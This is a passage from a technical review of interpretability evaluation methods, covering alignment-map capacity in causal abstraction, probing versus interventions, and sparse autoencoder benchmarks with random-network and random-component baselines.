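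All three kinds of map scored about 50% on a different algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in the final step. The theorem's construction would give 100%. The network hadn't lost the first object, since 1.28 million inputs all produced different activations. But in the third layer, the closest inputs with the same values of L and R were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different values, compared with only about twice as close before the first layer. The map therefore has to separate inputs that the network has pushed together. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map could memorise them and scored over 99% on them. With the full training set, it didn't exceed 55% even on the training examples. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for a function as complicated as the one in the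 proof.

The most informative experiment uses networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The input consists of three pairs, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then answers "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables.

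Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With a linear map, that algorithm scored 100% and its rival about 75%. They trained another network on the rival, which then scored 100% with a linear map, while the first algorithm scored about 65%. With a nonlinear map, the gap almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored 100% in the second. With this extra capacity, the scores no longer distinguished a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

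### Map capacity as a language model learns

The other main task is indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, for example Anna and Ben, and ends with "Ben gave it to", so the next word should be "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. The network chooses between two names, so the chance level is again 50%.

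Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They applied each map to the middle layer and swapped half of its coordinates. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the nonlinear map reached 100% on all four when they still had random weights. The table shows results for the largest model during training, with nonlinear maps of width 64.

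| Alignment map | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near-perfect from the start | Near-perfect |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Near-perfect, apart from a dip at step 1,000 | Near-perfect |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Imperfect at first | Perfect |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy | Close to perfect |

The model begins to learn the task at about step 3,000. A researcher who used only the 8-layer map would miss this change, because its scores are near-perfect both before and after that point. The rest of the curve shows that the capacity needed for a perfect alignment falls during training, from several nonlinear layers at the start to one at the end, when even a rotation comes close. This threshold reading separates the random model from the trained one, although both have the same score at the highest capacity.

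Training doesn't always make alignment easier. In the two smallest models, which never learned the task, the nonlinear map did worse after full training than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder to reach. They offer a similar explanation for the dip at step 1,000, when the largest model may rely mostly on word frequency, so its output depends little on the context.

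The thresholds also depend on how well each map was trained. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss barely moved between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then suddenly dropped. The run lasted about 7,800 steps, so stopping a quarter earlier could have led to the opposite conclusion. They also repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model with different random seeds. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but even the nonlinear map failed to align with it, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

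### Tests on new inputs

In the main language experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. A map could therefore learn something about each name and reuse it in new sentences, much as a probe can memorise the random label of each word in a control task. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map still aligned the trained 410-million-parameter model perfectly with the algorithm, and the linear map was reasonably accurate. The nonlinear map no longer aligned the model with random weights, so its earlier 100% accuracy on that model evidently depended on familiar names.

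This test is valuable because it restores the difference between the two models without restricting the map, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. In the equality tasks, the objects are random numbers, so the test inputs were already new. The nonlinear maps still scored over 80% on a random network and couldn't be used to distinguish the algorithm a network had learned from its rival. Those maps had probably learned to compare the objects, which works on new objects too.

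Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and place it in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised triviality arguments against simple accounts of what it means for a physical system to run a program. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, far too many systems count as running far too many programs. Many philosophers hoped to block these arguments by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

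Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep a permissive definition of running an algorithm. Any valid alignment map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms, at least in principle, and they think this is all the definition should require. But they deny that every valid map explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested cases. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the two pairs, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this kind of generalization.

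This gives Geiger and colleagues a reason to favour restricted maps. Later parts of a network can easily read a variable that a linear map can isolate, so the variable is more likely to play a role in the network's own computation. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks can do so. One such network, trained to repeat sequences, stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

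They also stress that the unrestricted maps are hard to find, and say that even deep reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues trained nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms. The difficulty of training therefore only partly protects against false alignments.

Sutter and colleagues are more hesitant about linear maps. In the language experiment, the linear score followed the model's own accuracy. They admit that this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Moreover, a method that assumes linear representations can't test whether representations are linear. They advise researchers to use linear maps if they have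 independent reasons to expect linearity, and otherwise to examine the trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. Methods developed for probes, such as control tasks, Pareto curves and description length, can also be used here, but none of them settled the dispute over which probe to use.

### Recoverable information and used information

In the circuit with two internal bits, the first bit holds L perfectly, but the output never depends on that bit. Even the simplest probe gets the full score, so a sufficiency curve for L would be at its maximum from the lowest capacity. Because the bit does contain the information, no baseline without input, control task or untrained copy of the circuit would reveal that the output doesn't depend on it. Finding that out requires changing the bit and checking whether the output changes.

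Geiger and colleagues make the same distinction in their criteria for when part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probing tests only whether the information is present. A probe finds the information in the circuit's first bit, but the circuit doesn't use it for the task.

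Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the refusal of harmful requests to show what each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, so changing the activations might not affect whether the model refuses. They mention cases in which a linear probe was accurate but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

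If an intervention at that layer does change how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal influence under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the model. Several explanations may fit all the evidence equally well, forming what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. For example, in the networks trained on known algorithms, interventions separated the two algorithms under a linear map, but under a nonlinear map both algorithms fitted nearly every swap and so fell into one equivalence class.

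An interchange intervention is stronger evidence than a probe's score that a network uses a variable, but only if the network still does the computation itself after the swap. In the two-bit circuit, swapping the first bit directly meets this condition and shows that the circuit doesn't use that bit. Swapping L through the nonlinear map also rewrites the answer bit, so the output changes and the circuit appears to use the first bit.

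## Sparse autoencoders: curves over dictionary size and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone, whereas probing and causal abstraction start from a variable the researcher named in advance. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept.

For an activation vector x, the standard version computes

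h = max(0, W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each number in h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions enforce sparsity directly, such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations.

The size of this abstraction has two measures, width (the number of features in the dictionary) and L0 (the average number active at once). The language model Gemma-2-2B has vectors of 2,304 numbers, and its public autoencoders have from about 4,000 to over a million features.

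Neither dictionary size nor sparsity measures capacity on its own. With 65,536 features and 50 active, doubling the dictionary size adds about 50 bits to the information needed to specify which features are active, and one more active feature adds about 10. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still explain nothing. It would only need a separate entry for every vector to reconstruct them all.

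The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

This is R² applied to whole vectors. An autoencoder that always outputs the average vector scores 0.

### Loss recovered and its zero point

Explained variance treats every direction alike, but a small error in one direction may disrupt the network more than a large error in another. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how well the network predicts the next token:

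loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

This is a normalised gain. The ceiling is the original network's loss, and the zero point is its loss after ablation, which replaces the activations with a constant vector. Karvonen and colleagues use a vector of zeros, but the average activation vector is another option. The table gives an invented example for autoencoders at two layers, with losses in nats per token.

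| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| With the reconstruction | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| With zeros | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| With the average vector | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 96% | 94% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 90% | 92.5% |

The autoencoder at layer A scores 96% or 90%, depending on the ablation. With zero ablation, it also scores higher than the one at layer B, although the reconstruction at layer B does less damage.

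Neither constant vector contains information about the text, but the loss with either may be well above the no-information baseline. Zeros in particular may be so unlike normal activations that the later layers produce confident but wrong predictions, which would make every autoencoder look better. A researcher could instead train the constant vector to minimise the loss, or use the loss of a prediction based only on token frequencies.

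Within one layer, the choice of ablation doesn't change how the autoencoders rank, but it does change the gaps between their scores. If another autoencoder at layer A had a loss of 2.2, it would score 2 points higher than the first under zero ablation and 5 points higher under mean ablation. A score can also be high even when the network predicts much worse. At layer A, a score of 96% means that the network gives the correct token about a third less probability, in the geometric mean, than it does without the autoencoder.

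### Widening the dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered generally rises with width. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, asked how many of the additional features affect the network's output. They tested seven autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 200 texts. The autoencoders had widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576 and approximately equal L0.

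A feature counted as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000. Across the 64-fold increase in width, the number of firing features rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number of causally active features rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, and fell to 171 at a width of 65,536 before rising again.

Sarkar and Deka measured causal activity with attribution patching. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a loss with respect to that activation, where the loss measured the change in the network's output. The product estimates the effect of removing the feature, so the network doesn't need a separate run for each one. They averaged the product's absolute value over the texts and set a threshold that 2% of the features in the narrowest dictionary exceeded, so the count of 328 at that width follows from the definition. They applied the same threshold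 to the wider dictionaries.

For 1,000 features, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of patching the activations. The correlation was only 0.36 with the effects of zero ablation. With the effects of mean ablation it was 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero. The features that count as causally active therefore depend on the intervention, much as loss recovered depends on the ablation.

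The 4.35-fold figure also depends on the threshold.

| Threshold, relative to the original | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in causally active features | 21.4-fold | 12.3-fold | 4.35-fold | 3.1-fold | 4.4-fold |

Before the analysis, Sarkar and Deka required growth to stay below tenfold for at least four of the five thresholds. It did so for only three, and Sarkar and Deka report the check as failed. They argue that the two loosest thresholds no longer separate signal from noise. But an appendix gives growth of 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth at a threshold of 0.3.

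Sparsity has an even larger effect. In a set of autoencoders whose L0 was not held fixed as width changed, the causal count rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to more features firing per token in the wider dictionaries. A curve over width is therefore hard to interpret unless L0 is held fixed.

Even with L0 fixed, the scoring rule can slow the growth. Suppose a feature scores 1.5 times the threshold, and a wider dictionary replaces it with two features, each active on half of the original's occasions. Each scores 0.75 times the threshold, so the count falls by one although the combined effect is unchanged. Sarkar and Deka suggest that such splitting explains the dip at 65,536, but it could lower the count at every width. If the total score over all features stays about the same, the number that can exceed a fixed threshold is limited, whatever the network computes.

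They nevertheless fit a curve that levels off at about 1,990 features and interpret that limit as a property of the layer. The fit uses four points, and the bootstrap interval for the limit runs from 545 to 5,130. A control with a random encoder in place of the trained one also weakens the interpretation. The causal count at the narrowest width rose from 328 to 3,040 because nearly every feature then fired, so a high count does not show that the autoencoder has learned more about the network. The study gives reasonable evidence that most of the additional features have small average effects on the output, but not that the number of important directions is close to its limit.

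### Rankings across sparsity levels

SAEBench uses eight measures to test more than 200 autoencoders, which cover seven designs, three widths and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The designs include BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of vectors, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first features must roughly reconstruct the input on their own. The table shows how the rankings change with L0 on Gemma-2-2B at a width of about 65,000.

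| Measure | Sparser autoencoders | Denser autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | L0 below 100: clear differences, with BatchTopK first and ReLU last | L0 from 100 to 500: most designs nearly equal |
| Probing with one feature | L0 from 40 to 200: Matryoshka among the best | L0 above 200: ReLU has the best scores overall |
| Separating related concepts | L0 from 40 to 200: Matryoshka usually best | L0 above 200: Matryoshka often not best |

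The design that performs best at one L0 can lose at another. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the curves. Rankings also change with width. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, Matryoshka's advantages are clearest at the largest width and may disappear at smaller ones.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka does best, are doubtful. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession. The researcher deletes the N features most associated with the cue and measures how much the classifier improves. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher deletes the features associated with one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

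Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested these measures on 35 autoencoders trained on artificial activations, for which the true features are known. For spurious correlation removal, the rank correlation between an autoencoder's score and how closely its dictionary matched the true features was 0.65 when N was 10, −0.15 when N was 100 and −0.64 when N was 500. Eleven of the 35 autoencoders scored higher than a perfect dictionary even when N was 10. For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was −0.03 when N was 10. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, recommends abandoning both measures.

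However, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides independent support for Matryoshka. In its tests on artificial activations, Matryoshka had the best scores for probing and for recovering the true features, although its explained variance was poor.

### How many features a probe may read

In sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues used on neurons, one can also vary k, the number of autoencoder features given to a linear probe. SAEBench selects the k features whose average activations differ most between the two classes, then trains the probe on those.

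On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured an accuracy of 72% with one feature from a public autoencoder and 85% with five. Karvonen and colleagues report 65% for a probe that reads the network's own coordinates instead of features. The autoencoder therefore helps when the probe can read only a few numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary methods under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and noisy labels. Chanin summarises the result as negative for the autoencoders, because plain logistic regression did better. This is compatible with the advantage at small k. The autoencoder puts concepts into fewer numbers but discards part of the vector, and a probe that can read the whole vector doesn't need concepts to be concentrated in a few numbers.

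Chanin's artificial data also shows which k gives the most informative ranking. The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the match with the true features.

| Target | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of two or three true features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

When the target is a single feature, 16 inputs are too many to distinguish the autoencoders, because nearly every trained one reaches an accuracy above 99%, even though their match with the true features ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. When the target is a combination of features, one input is too few. So the useful part of the curve depends on how many features make up the target, which nobody knows in advance for a real language model.

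Among autoencoders of similar design, the ranking at one k may not hold at another. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka on Gemma-2-2B and found a rank correlation of −0.4 between their scores at k = 1 and k = 10. With so few variants, this could easily be noise. The top-scoring variant at k = 1 was different for each of three training seeds. Scores also varied when the test was rerun on one unchanged autoencoder, so a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 3.5 percentage points. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5 reduces this threshold to 0.4 points.

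### Autoencoders on random networks

A high score may also come from the text or the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In some versions, they replaced the weights, either including or excluding the word embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another version used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

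Heap and colleagues then scored how well a language model could interpret 100 features from each autoencoder. It wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples also activated it. At the largest model size, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. At the smallest sizes, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones.

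The likely reason is that a random network preserves the identity of each word, as Zhang and Bowman found with untrained encoders. In one randomised network, a feature at layer 12 responded to the word "small", while a feature at layer 8 of the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two tokens. This entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference because a description of a single-word feature can be perfectly accurate.

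Heap and colleagues note that loss recovered doesn't work for this comparison, because a randomised network predicts text very badly with or without the autoencoder. The metric's denominator is then a difference between two high losses.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their interpretability scores, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap in their own results also narrows as models grow, and that useful concepts in chess need not be as rare as words are in text. They conclude only that average interpretability scores can't show whether autoencoders find anything in trained networks that random ones lack.

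### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline keeps the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trains only the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to the starting direction at or above 0.8. A third baseline keeps the encoder's directions random and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

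| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

(For the random decoder, the table uses starting directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations.)

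No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches fully trained autoencoders on every measure, although they conclude that their baselines match them. In the headline comparison, the probing score comes from the random decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds and a noisy test, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality.

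The random decoder is also a poor control for probing, because the probe's inputs are feature activations from the encoder, which is fully trained in this baseline. The random encoder is a better control. It scores 8 points below the trained autoencoder with one feature and 12 points below with five. It also falls slightly below the 65% that Karvonen and colleagues report for the network's own coordinates. These results suggest that training the encoder helps a very restricted probe, and that learned decoder directions matter less for this test.

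The editing result is harder to dismiss. The test changes features so that, for example, the network outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at the intended change with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The trained and soft-frozen autoencoders exceed 0.5 by about the same amount, and the random decoder exceeds it by very little. At layer 19, all the autoencoders scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test couldn't distinguish their edits from no edit.

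Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions stay too close to their random initial values to represent meaningful features. But a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. They also tried a minimum of 0.95, which reduces that share to about 10%. With this stricter limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68. This result is better evidence that the editing score doesn't require learned directions.

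Korznikov and colleagues also tested feature recovery on artificial vectors of 100 numbers built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its random baselines again came close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and propose requiring new designs to beat the random baselines by a clear margin.
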